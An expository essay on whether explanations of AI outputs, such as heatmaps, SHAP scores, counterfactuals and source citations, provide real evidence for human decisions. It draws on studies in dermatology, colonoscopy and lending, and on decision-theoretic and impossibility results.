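# Can Explanations of AI Outputs Serve as Evidence for Human Decisions?

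## What an explanation must do to count as evidence

An explanation of an AI output is anything presented with the output that describes what drove the model or gives reasons to think the answer is right. Coloured overlays on medical images, written arguments and lists of sources are all examples. The research field that builds and tests explanations is called explainable AI, or XAI. It grew quickly in the 2010s, when neural networks with too many parameters for anyone to read began to inform decisions about diagnoses, loans and jail sentences. Laws such as the US Fair Credit Reporting Act and the EU's General Data Protection Regulation added to the demand for explanations.

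*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an explanation as "the evidence, support, or reasoning related to a system's output or process". This definition sets no standard of quality, so an explanation can be wrong, uninformative or unintelligible and still meet it. Someone who has to act on an output needs a stricter definition.

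A dermatologist must decide whether to biopsy a mole. A model classifies the photograph as melanoma and advises a biopsy, and a heatmap highlights the lower left of the lesion. The dermatologist looks there more closely, finds an irregular streak and agrees. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) use almost this case in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* to show the gap in this reasoning. The heatmap shows which part of the image the model relied on, but not why. A doctor who finds a genuine sign of melanoma in the highlighted area will assume that the model responded to it. But the same area may contain a ruler or a surgeon's pen mark, which also correlate with melanoma in photographs, presumably because doctors measure and mark the lesions that worry them. Alone, the heatmap justifies believing only that something in the lower left affected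 the model's score, and only if the heatmap method works properly.

### Kinds of explanation

The heatmap is a feature attribution, which scores each part of the input (a pixel, a word, a variable such as income) by how much it contributed to the output. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a small change to the input that would have changed the output. For the mole, a more even border might have led the model to answer "benign". Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, suggest that in colonoscopy a counterfactual could point to bubbles that the doctor should clear away before taking another picture. They add that such methods also pick out regions that make no clinical sense.

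For skin images, some systems retrieve earlier photographs that resemble the new one, together with their diagnoses. The doctor can then judge whether the resemblance is medically relevant. Chanda and colleagues cite a review in which 7 of 29 studies of explainable AI for skin images used this approach.

Other explanations are text, such as post-hoc rationales, which are arguments for an answer written after the answer is produced. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, describe systems in which a separate text generator learns from explanations that people have written. This training teaches the generator to sound like a person giving reasons, but it doesn't guarantee that the reasons were the model's. Readers may find this hard to notice because a fluent explanation from a human expert is normally a sign of competence. *Coherent Without Grounding,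 Grounded Without Success* (2026) warns that fluency can mislead when a language model writes the explanation.

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its answer. Because it comes first, it can influence the answer, unlike a rationale written afterwards. A system may also quote a source, which is a passage or document that the reader can open. Unlike the other kinds of explanation, a source exists independently of the model and bears on the question itself.

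### Three claims that an explanation may support

The dermatologist might want the heatmap as evidence for any of three claims. The first is that the model's answer is correct and the mole is a melanoma. The second is that the model reached that answer because of the streak. The third is that the dermatologist's decision to do a biopsy rests on grounds that a colleague, the patient or a court could later trace and test.

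An explanation can support the correctness of an answer without accurately describing the model. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical text classifier whose heatmap highlights random content words whenever the answer is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users find highlighted words more convincing than highlighted punctuation, so they accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, and their results improve. The highlighting is a very good but disguised signal of correctness, and it has nothing to do with how the classifier works.

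An explanation can accurately describe how a model reached a wrong answer, and *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) points out that nothing then ensures that the user will reject the answer. A heatmap that accurately shows the model responding to a ruler is useful to a dermatologist, who knows that rulers have no bearing on cancer. Someone without the relevant knowledge can mistake the model's bad reason for a good one.

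Traceable grounds, which let others check what a decision rested on, are a separate matter. If the dermatologist writes "irregular streak, lower left" in the patient's file, a colleague can check the note against the photograph, even if the model responded to the ruler. A saved heatmap would record only what was on the screen, which may not be what the doctor relied on. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, distinguished what participants saw from what they relied on. Participants saw source documents next to the model's verdict and, in some groups, an explanation marking the passages that had most affected the model. After each decision, they indicated what it rested on: the verdict, the model's stated certainty, the explanation, the documents, their own knowledge or something else. These answers are self-reports, and people can be wrong about their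 own reasons, but they at least concern the human decision.

One view is that a person can do without explanations altogether. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) takes the reliabilist position that a belief in a model's output is justified if the process behind it is reliable. Access to the model's internals can help show that reliability, but is often optional. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) likewise denies that explainability is either necessary or sufficient for the justified use of a model. This seems right when the claim to be supported is that the output is correct. A dermatologist who knows that the model was right on 95 of the last 100 comparable moles has a strong reason to take its advice, with or without a heatmap. But the track record doesn't show whether the model is wrong about the present mole, and it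 gives the patient nothing specific to dispute.

### Evidence as a likelihood ratio

Statisticians have a standard way of saying how strongly an observation supports a claim. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the observation if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. At 1 the observation is no evidence either way; above 1 it supports the claim, and below 1 it counts against it. The ratio acts on the odds, which are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

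odds after the observation = odds before the observation × likelihood ratio

Suppose a model is right in 70% of cases, and a convincing explanation accompanies 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The likelihood ratio of a convincing explanation is then 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125. Before seeing the explanation, the odds that the answer is right are 70 to 30, or 2.33. Multiplying the two gives odds of 2.625, so a convincing explanation raises the probability that the answer is right from 70% to 72.4%.

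| | Convincing explanation | Unconvincing explanation | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 630 | 70 | 700 |
| Wrong answers | 240 | 60 | 300 |
| Share of answers that are right | 72.4% | 53.8% | 70% |

A convincing explanation raises the user's confidence by less than two and a half percentage points, even though nine in ten right answers come with one, because wrong answers often do too. To raise confidence from 70% to 95%, it would need a likelihood ratio of about 8, so convincing explanations could accompany no more than about 11% of wrong answers. Unconvincing explanations are more informative, since they lower confidence to 53.8%, but they occur in only 13% of cases. Real users may also respond to explanations without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. In the experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised acceptance of right advice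 from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7% of cases) as without them (40.0%).

The likelihood ratio also applies to claims about the model. A heatmap over the streak supports "the model used the streak" only if the map would probably have looked different had the model used the ruler instead. A method that colours the middle of every lesion would produce the same map in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1, even if the map looks sensible.

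Some researchers build explanations from these quantities. *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations* (2019) proposes explaining a model's predictions using the logarithm of the likelihood ratio, known as the weight of evidence. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) contrasts this with LIME and SHAP, two popular attribution methods that score a feature by how it changes the model's predicted probability. But the likelihoods themselves come from a statistical model, so a large weight for "irregular streak" is evidence about the mole only to the extent that the model has correctly estimated how common such streaks are in melanomas and in harmless moles.

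How do ordinary heatmaps fare? Several older findings put them close to 1 as evidence of correctness. *ReLaX* (2021) describes earlier work on classifiers of retinal scans in which eye specialists confirmed that the heatmaps lay on the right regions, and in which the heatmaps for wrong predictions lay there too. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019) averaged the maps of 500 randomly chosen test images per dataset. Right and wrong predictions looked obviously different on artificial data, but no such pattern was obvious on real chest X-rays. (Averages could hide differences between individual images.)

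Thijssen and colleagues found that heatmaps can help distinguish right diagnoses from wrong ones. They ran four algorithms on 2,133 images of 376 colorectal polyps, checked the diagnoses against laboratory examination of the tissue, and measured how much of each heatmap lay on the polyp rather than its surroundings. For each additional percentage point on the polyp, the odds of a right diagnosis rose by a factor of between 1.013 and 1.039, depending on the algorithm. If the effect accumulates evenly, 50 more points on the polyp would multiply the odds by about 1.9 for the algorithm with the weakest association and 6.8 for the one with the strongest. The heatmaps therefore provide evidence, but its strength varies a great deal, and it was weakest for the most accurate algorithm. Nobody had yet repeated the test on outside data, and the researchers caution against trusting a diagnosis merely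 because its heatmap is in the right place. Still, the study shows that researchers can establish whether a display is evidence by comparing it across right and wrong answers.

### Usability features

A usability feature makes a system quicker or more satisfying to use, or makes its users more confident and more willing to accept its output. These gains are worthwhile but not enough to count as evidence, because each can increase just as much when the output is wrong.

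*Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* reports a clear case. Nine physicians made 270 assessments of outlines that software had drawn around diseased tissue on spinal scans. When the software also displayed its uncertainty, the physicians' average trust rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale and their review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds. A busy clinic would welcome both changes. Neither figure says whether the physicians trusted the good outlines more than the bad ones. (An uncertainty display is also not a reason for the output, so no explanation in the usual sense produced these gains.)

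In dermatology, Chanda and colleagues found that doctors were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the system more when it gave explanations. In a later study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), an overlapping team acknowledged that such findings rested mainly on self-reports, and also measured accuracy. The 76 dermatologists reached a balanced accuracy (the average of the rates at which they recognised melanomas and harmless moles) of 79.9% with plain AI advice and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. This result is better than a trust score because it depends on the diagnoses being right, but the doctors saw the same images first without and then with explanations, so a second look may account for part of the gain.

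Acceptance is the most misleading of these measures, because it looks like a judgement on the answer. *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?* (2023) reanalyses a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each graded brain tumours on 25 scans with the help of a model and its heatmaps. The surgeons rated how closely the coloured area matched their clinical judgement, from 0 to 10. The average was 6.45 for the 649 decisions that agreed with the model and 3.82 for the 95 that did not. Part of this gap may exist because surgeons who already agreed with the model liked its heatmap better. In separate tests on two kinds of medical image, however, the same researchers had found no statistical difference in plausibility between right and wrong predictions. If people accept answers based on plausibility, and plausibility does not vary with correctness, then acceptance carries no information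 about correctness either. A theorem in the paper shows that, in that case, the person and the model together can never be more accurate than the better of the two alone.

### What the different studies measure

Fidelity, also called faithfulness or correctness, is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output. The term "correctness" can mislead, because an explanation can be faithful even when the output is wrong. Researchers measure fidelity by testing the model. A typical test erases the words that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the output changes. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgments cannot measure fidelity, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and not need the explanation. They also think it is futile to ask whether a method is simply faithful or not, because every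 explanation simplifies and is therefore unfaithful somewhere. It is more useful to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or range of inputs.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) stresses that an explanation can be plausible even if the model was wrong or the explanation is unfaithful. Researchers measure plausibility by collecting ratings or, more cheaply, by computing how much the explanation overlaps with what an expert would have marked. In *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), for example, a plausible heatmap for pneumonia covers the parts of the lung where a radiologist would expect signs of the disease. A plausible but unfaithful explanation can do serious harm. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with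 a reasonable-looking explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Comprehensibility is how well people can use an explanation to form true beliefs about the model. Experiments test it through tasks, mainly forward simulation, in which participants predict the model's output. Asking participants whether they understood is a poor substitute. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 200 people and found that participants' ratings of their own understanding correlated with successful prediction only when the explanations were fully correct. Users ordinarily cannot tell whether an explanation is fully correct.

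An explanation improves oversight if it helps a person watching the system detect more of its errors and intervene at the right moments. To measure this, researchers need cases in which they know the right answer and the model sometimes fails, and they must count justified and unjustified interventions separately. In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman and her co-authors call it an "upstream" outcome when people understand an explanation or find it intuitive. For them, the goal is a better decision, and they define its value formally.

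Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, made an early attempt to classify such studies, distinguishing three levels of evaluation. Application-grounded evaluation tests explanations with real users doing the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that lay people can do, such as forward simulation and counterfactual simulation, in which participants say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and scores explanations by a formal proxy for quality. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought this cheapest level most appropriate once experiments with people had validated the kind of model being evaluated. The field largely went ahead without such experiments. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable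 AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched 18,254 papers on explainability and interpretability by keyword and found 253 with terms that suggested an evaluation involving people. Only 128 of these, 0.7% of the total, included a human study of any kind.

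## What theory says an explanation can add

Before running an experiment, researchers can use decision theory to calculate how much an explanation could improve a decision. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a decision using four elements. The state is the fact the decision-maker does not know, such as whether a patient has a disease. The actions are the available options, such as ordering a biopsy or not. A utility function scores every combination of action and state. A signal is anything the decision-maker sees before acting, which may include the input (the patient's images and records), the model's output and the explanation.

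In their biopsy example, doing a biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not. Not doing one scores a fixed amount in between, which they set at 0.5 for illustration. With these scores, a biopsy is the better choice whenever the probability of disease is above 50%.

The yardstick is an ideal agent who knows exactly how often each signal goes with each state, updates beliefs by Bayes' rule and always takes the action with the highest expected utility. The agent's average score with a signal V is

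R(V) = average, over all values v of the signal, of the best action's expected utility given v

Without any signal, the agent must treat everyone alike and earns a baseline score, R(nothing). The difference R(V) − R(nothing) is the value of the information in V. No person who sees only V can score higher than R(V) on average.

### Why an ideal agent gains nothing

Software usually computes an explanation z, such as a heatmap, a set of SHAP scores or a counterfactual, from the input x and the output y. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation has no value to an ideal agent who already has x and y.

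1. A fixed procedure turns x and y into z, so each pair of x and y has only one possible z.
2. An agent who knows x and y could therefore have predicted z. The probability of seeing it is 1 if the patient has the disease and 1 if not, which makes its likelihood ratio 1.
3. An observation with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds where they were. The agent believes the same after seeing x, y and z as after seeing x and y.
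4. The same beliefs lead to the same action and the same average score, so R(x, y, z) = R(x, y).

The published proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. He showed that a "garbling" of a signal, meaning anything someone could produce from that signal without knowing the state, is never worth more than the signal itself. The model computes its prediction y from the input x, so by the same argument an ideal agent who has the whole input doesn't need the prediction either.

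In an invented example, a clinic photographs 400 moles that differ only in whether they have an irregular streak and whether a ruler is in the picture, with 100 moles for each combination. The model answers "melanoma" if it detects a streak or a ruler, and the explanation names the streak if there is one and otherwise the ruler.

| | Ruler in the picture | No ruler |
|---|---|---|
| Streak | 90 melanomas; output "melanoma", explanation "streak" | 70 melanomas; output "melanoma", explanation "streak" |
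| No streak | 20 melanomas; output "melanoma", explanation "ruler" | 0 melanomas; output "benign", explanation blank |

Only 180 of the 400 moles (45%) are melanomas, so an agent without any signal does best by biopsying nobody, which scores 0.5. An ideal agent who sees the pictures biopsies only the moles with a streak and scores (0.9 + 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.65. Adding the output and the explanation changes nothing, because the agent already knows that a picture with a ruler and no streak will produce "melanoma" and "ruler".

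A busy doctor, by contrast, may follow the output without further analysis. The model flags 300 moles, of which 60% are melanomas, and this doctor scores (300 × 0.6 + 100 × 0.5) / 400 = 0.575. The explanation divides the flagged moles into 200 marked "streak", 80% of them melanomas, and 100 marked "ruler", 20% of them melanomas. If the doctor skips the biopsy whenever the explanation is "ruler", the score rises by 0.075 to 0.65, matching that of the ideal agent, whose own score does not improve with the explanation.

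The theorem assumes that the explanation comes from the input and output alone. A laboratory report that the system fetches from another hospital adds new facts, so it could help even an ideal agent. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows how common melanoma is among pictures of every possible kind, which nobody knows for real photographs with millions of pixels.

### How people can still gain

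Guo and colleagues describe several ways an agent can fall short of the ideal. A misinformed agent perceives the input imprecisely, like a doctor who overlooks the streak. An explanation helps this agent if it is easier to read than the picture. A misoptimizing agent has accurate beliefs but doesn't reliably act on them, perhaps for lack of time. An explanation may help this agent judge how far to trust the output. A common shortcut is to check whether the explanation highlights the features the person would have used.

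This shortcut requires some knowledge of the subject. Someone without any would need something more direct, such as the probability that the output is right. Jessica Hullman finds it ironic that the field often does not count such statements of uncertainty as explanations.

### Three measures of value

The framework defines three values, which researchers can estimate one after another.

The theoretic value of explanation is R(input) − R(nothing), which is 0.15 in the clinic. It depends on the decision, not on any particular explanation. If it is close to zero, the details of individual cases hardly matter to the decision, so there is little point in helping people read them.

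The human-complementary value accounts for the decisions people already make without the explanation. Researchers collect those decisions, calculate the score an ideal agent could achieve using only them, and subtract that score from R(input). For doctors who follow the model's output, the result is 0.65 − 0.575 = 0.075.

The behavioral value of an explanation is the difference in average score between people who receive it and people who don't, which a randomised experiment can measure. It is negative if the explanation makes decisions worse. It can exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who treats every case alike. Guo and colleagues take such a result as a sign that the task was badly designed, because telling participants how common the disease is might also have improved their scores.

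They estimated the theoretic value for the biopsy example from hospital records and chest X-rays, using blood tests for heart dysfunction to define the disease. The ideal agent gained about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score, so there was room for explanations to help. They also measured the value of four kinds of explanation without the X-rays and records: LIME scores, SHAP scores, the most similar case with the same prediction, and the most similar case with the opposite prediction. Similar cases had more value than the scores, but all four had far less than 0.12. Most of the possible gain would have to come from people making better use of the X-rays and records.

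The human-complementary value also came to about 0.12, but this is weak evidence about doctors, because a rule-based program that processed radiology reports stood in for them. No two X-rays are identical, so an agent who memorised the data would look perfect. To avoid this, the researchers sorted similar cases into groups, and a different grouping could give a different value. The framework still helped to explain why explanations improved decisions in one earlier experiment and barely affected them in another.

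All three values depend on the utility function capturing what matters. A commenter on Hullman's blog post about the framework described a case where it might not. An AI counsellor advises a student not to major in physics, correctly predicting that she would be more likely to regret it. If the explanation is that the department mistreats women, some students might sign up out of indignation. Measured by regret, the explanation has made their decisions worse, even though they may have good reasons for them. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where researchers have misspecified the decision.

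### Does an explanation have to make the answer verifiable?

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations help with decisions only to the extent that they let a person verify the answer. Helping here means achieving complementary performance, where a person and a model together do better than either would alone.

Their main example is a maze. A model outputs that there is a way through, and its explanation is a line from entrance to exit. Finding a path can take a long search, but checking that the line crosses no walls is quick. NP-complete problems have the same asymmetry, since they seem to take exponential time to solve although a proposed solution is easy to check.

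Even a poor model is useful to someone who can verify its answers perfectly. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies images with 80% accuracy alone and gets help from a model that is right 10% of the time. If this person always recognises the model's right answers and works out the rest alone, their expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%.

An explanation may let a person verify an answer only in part. If a line drawn through a maze crosses a wall, that path fails, but another may exist. A line covering 90% of the path would probably save enough effort to be useful. But if the question is which of three exits is nearest, Fok and Weld expect the path to one exit to help little, because the person would still have to find paths to the other two.

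Explanations of the same type can also differ in whether they let a user verify the answer. A user can verify where Albert Einstein was born from a highlighted sentence in a trusted source that names Ulm, but highlights in a film review are not enough to verify that the review is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the model answers "positive" and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. This is a credible reason, but the answer is wrong because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A model can also give a bad reason for a right answer, which the user then wrongly rejects. Even a user who avoids that mistake has to solve the problem from scratch.

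Some answers cannot be verified when the decision is due. For example, whether a defendant will reoffend depends partly on events that haven't happened yet. This is a problem for the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which is accepting a model's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. If two borrowers submit identical applications, and one repays while the other defaults, a loan officer who followed the same advice both times relied on it appropriately only once by this definition. Fok and Weld would instead judge the strategy of relying on the model by whether the model was likely to do better than the person.

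To support their theory, Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from published experiments by whether explanations let people verify the AI's answer. They did so for five tasks, including mazes and trivia questions, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 tasks showed it, and in those three, people also achieved it with just the model's recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged which tasks were verifiable after the results were public, and mazes differ from bail decisions in many ways besides verifiability.

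Guo and colleagues reject the theory. They argue that an explanation's usefulness matches its verifiability only to the extent that the explanation directly reveals the state, and that the theory leaves out the correlations among explanations, outputs and inputs. For instance, a general summary of a model's accuracy doesn't verify any single answer, but it might help people make better use of their own knowledge. The clinic example supports this objection. The explanation "ruler" doesn't verify that a mole is harmless, since one in five of these moles is a melanoma, but it can still improve the doctor's decisions.

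An explanation can therefore help without being verifiable, but the help from a verifiable one depends less on what the user knows. The doctor must know roughly how often the model is wrong in such cases to benefit from "ruler", while anyone who can recognise a wall can check a path through a maze. The dispute is also partly about the meaning of "verification". Fok and Weld allow for degrees of it, and if every clue that shifts the probabilities counts as a small degree, the two sides agree, but the theory then predicts very little.

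### Verification without understanding

A person can verify an answer without understanding the grounds for it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is now an extreme case. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on November 20, 2026, that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long and would take more than six months to read at one line per second without a break. Yet Lean's community certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026).

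This was possible because Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean's kernel, a program that checks proofs, confirms that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. People still have to check that the formal statement correctly expresses the Riemann hypothesis, but that takes far less work than following the proof. Researchers had already written such a statement for Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics, as *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reports. The Lean website describes a project with a similar division of labour, in which people direct the work through roadmaps, AI contributors write and review the code, and the kernel checks the proofs.

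The check establishes that the hypothesis is true, and *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed the result. None of these checks gives any insight into why the hypothesis is true or how Alpöge and Claude arrived at the proof. Few other decisions allow a check like this. For a mole, the closest equivalent is a laboratory examination of the tissue, which requires the biopsy that the doctor is deciding whether to do.

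### What feature attributions cannot guarantee

In the clinic, the explanation always named something that the model had responded to. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, examined whether users can rely on explanations to do this. Their theorems cover attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to the difference between the model's output for this case and its average output over a baseline, a set of comparison cases. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. The popular methods SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

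The problem already appears with one feature. Suppose two lending models use only income, and the baseline consists of three equally common incomes.

| | Income 20,000 | Income 40,000 (the applicant) | Income 60,000 | Average | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 | +0.1 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 | +0.1 |

Completeness means that income's score must be 0.6 − 0.5 = +0.1 for both models. But a higher income would help the applicant under model A and hurt them under model B, so an applicant who learns only that income contributed +0.1 cannot tell whether earning more would help.

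The general theorem needs two assumptions. First, the feature can vary around the present case, and some of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the local behaviour in question with straight-line pieces elsewhere, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Under these assumptions, for any local behaviour and any score, some model in the class has both. The same score can therefore come from a model whose output, near the present case, rises with the feature, falls with it or does not depend on it.

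Bilodeau and colleagues state the consequence in terms of a test that uses the score to choose between two hypotheses about the model, such as "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability that the test keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Taking the worst case for each,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

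A coin flip does equally well, with 0.5 for both, so the user has no guarantee that the evidence has a likelihood ratio above 1.

This result covers worst cases, and the scores may be much more reliable for a particular trained network. Still, the problem also arises in models that aren't contrived. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of very simple curves with one random coefficient, the score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. In their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and Integrated Gradients mostly did little better than guessing. Querying the model many times is more reliable. If the output cannot change too steeply, about 20,000 queries are enough to find out whether a 5% change in any of ten pixels moves the output by more than 1%. This test raises no false alarms and detects over 90% of the models that are sensitive to these pixels. But it requires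 access to the model, which a patient or loan applicant rarely has.

*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) shows that counterfactuals and gradients (which measure how steeply the output changes with each feature) are also uninformative without strong assumptions about the model. But it also shows that SHAP is informative for shallow decision trees, and that counterfactuals are informative for models whose output cannot change too abruptly.

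Users cannot tell from the explanation whether the model is one of these simpler ones. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 32-year-old applicant whose bank rejects her and advises her to raise her account balance from $4,000 to $14,000. She will probably assume that $15,000 would also be enough, and that the advice will still hold in two years, when she has saved the money. With a complicated model, either assumption may be false even though the counterfactual is formally correct. The paper proposes that the bank add a card stating the limits of the advice. On the sample card, for a simple decision tree, the advice holds only as long as the applicant's savings stay above a stated amount and she doesn't open a checking account.

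### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The applicant may think the bank made a mistake, and may not want advice on how to qualify next time. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) studied what three popular methods could do for her: counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors, which looks for conditions that are enough to produce the model's decision. They count a decision as wrong if it differs from the one the bank would reach by applying its own threshold to the applicant's true probability of repaying, given her data.

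An explanation may clash with common sense, for example if asking for a larger loan would have improved the applicant's chances. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that even if common sense is right, the clash shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near her case. In a slightly adjusted version of one of their counterexamples, each applicant has a value x equal to the true probability of repayment, and the bank wants to approve people above 0.5. For values below 0.5, the model overestimates the probability as 2x. It gives an applicant at 0.20 an estimate of 0.40, so the bank rejects her. The counterfactual is that she would have received the loan at 0.26, where the estimate is 0.52. She can fairly complain that the bank treats nearly identical people differently, but her rejection is correct, and the bank's mistake is to approve people at 0.26.

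The researchers found a similar case in real data. Their decision tree, trained on 800 of the 1,000 records in a German credit dataset, rejected someone who had requested a loan of 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382. Lending this way is absurd, but that doesn't show whether the applicant was creditworthy.

They argue that three other kinds of evidence could overturn a decision. The bank may have used incorrect data, and correcting it may reverse the decision. The applicant may have relevant facts that the model never considered. Or equally well-supported models may disagree about her. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve her and 70 would reject her, then at least 30 are wrong, whichever decision is right. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion, that counterfactuals are an inefficient way to find errors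 in data or computation.

Despite the proofs, explanations can still be of some use to someone who disputes a decision. A model's error on a similar case may be evidence that it also erred in the disputed one, but only weak evidence, since most models err somewhere. Freiesleben and colleagues also set ethical objections aside. A faithful explanation showing that the model used a protected characteristic, such as religion, could be grounds for a challenge even if the prediction was accurate.

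None of these proofs can show how people will respond to an explanation. In the clinic, a doctor who reads "ruler" may disregard the output and gain the full 0.075. Another may be reassured that the system gives reasons at all and keep following every output, which gains nothing. A third may lose faith in the system and stop ordering biopsies, which lowers the score from 0.575 to 0.5. The explanation and its theoretic value are the same in all three cases, so only experiments with doctors can determine which response is typical.

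## Tests of whether feature attributions match the model

A doctor who disregards an output because the explanation was "ruler" is right to do so only if the model responded to a ruler. The impossibility theorems rule out a general guarantee for the popular attribution methods, so researchers have to test these methods on particular models. Those tests need an exact definition of what a score is supposed to measure, and the best-known definition comes from game theory.

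### Shapley values by hand

In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP applies this rule to a model, with features as the players and the output as the winnings. The calculation starts from a baseline case and switches the features, one at a time, to the values of the case being explained. A feature's score is the average change in output from switching that feature, over all possible orders.

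In an invented example, a lender's model starts every applicant at 40 points. It adds 10 for a steady job and 30 for having both a high income and savings. The model gives 80 points to an applicant with all three and 40 to the baseline, an applicant with none of them.

| Order of switching | Job | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|
| job, income, savings | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| job, savings, income | 10 | 30 | 0 |
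| income, job, savings | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| income, savings, job | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| savings, job, income | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| savings, income, job | 10 | 30 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 10 | 15 | 15 |

The three scores add up to the 40 points that separate the applicant from the baseline. For d features, the general formula is

score of feature i = sum, over all sets S of other features, of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

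Here |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest have baseline values. The factorial term is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that distributes the whole difference, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to players who never change the result, and, when two games are added together, gives each player the sum of their scores in the two games. The number of sets doubles with each added feature, so beyond about 20 features software usually estimates the scores from a sample. For models built from decision trees, a faster method can compute the scores exactly.

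Suppose instead that the baseline is an applicant who has savings but no steady job or high income, and who also scores 40. Savings never change during the switching, so they get 0 points, while income gets 30 in every order and the job still gets 10. Savings have dropped from 15 points to 0, even though the model, the applicant and the 40-point difference are the same as before. Sarpong and Commey (2026) work through a similar case with two features in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods, and conclude that both answers are valid relative to their baselines. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) also warns that a relevant feature can become irrelevant under another baseline.

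When the baseline is a set of comparison applicants, a common version of SHAP fills in each missing feature without regard to the others. If high incomes and high savings nearly always go together, the software then runs the model on combinations that rarely occur, such as a high income with low savings. The alternative is to average only over applicants who share the same values for the features already switched, which gives different scores when features are correlated.

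LIME makes many altered copies of a case and records the model's output for each. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original, and uses the coefficients as scores. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) notes that these scores do not add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline, and that a new sample of copies can produce a different explanation for the same patient. KernelSHAP, a widely used version of SHAP, uses the same kind of regression but with a particular set of weights that yields Shapley values.

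### Removing or keeping the highlighted features

Researchers usually turn the erasure test of fidelity, and its reverse, into two quantities:

comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without the highlighted features)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(only the highlighted features)

Here f(x) is the model's output for the whole input. A good set of highlights has high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted parts greatly lowers the output, and a sufficiency near zero, because keeping only those parts preserves it.

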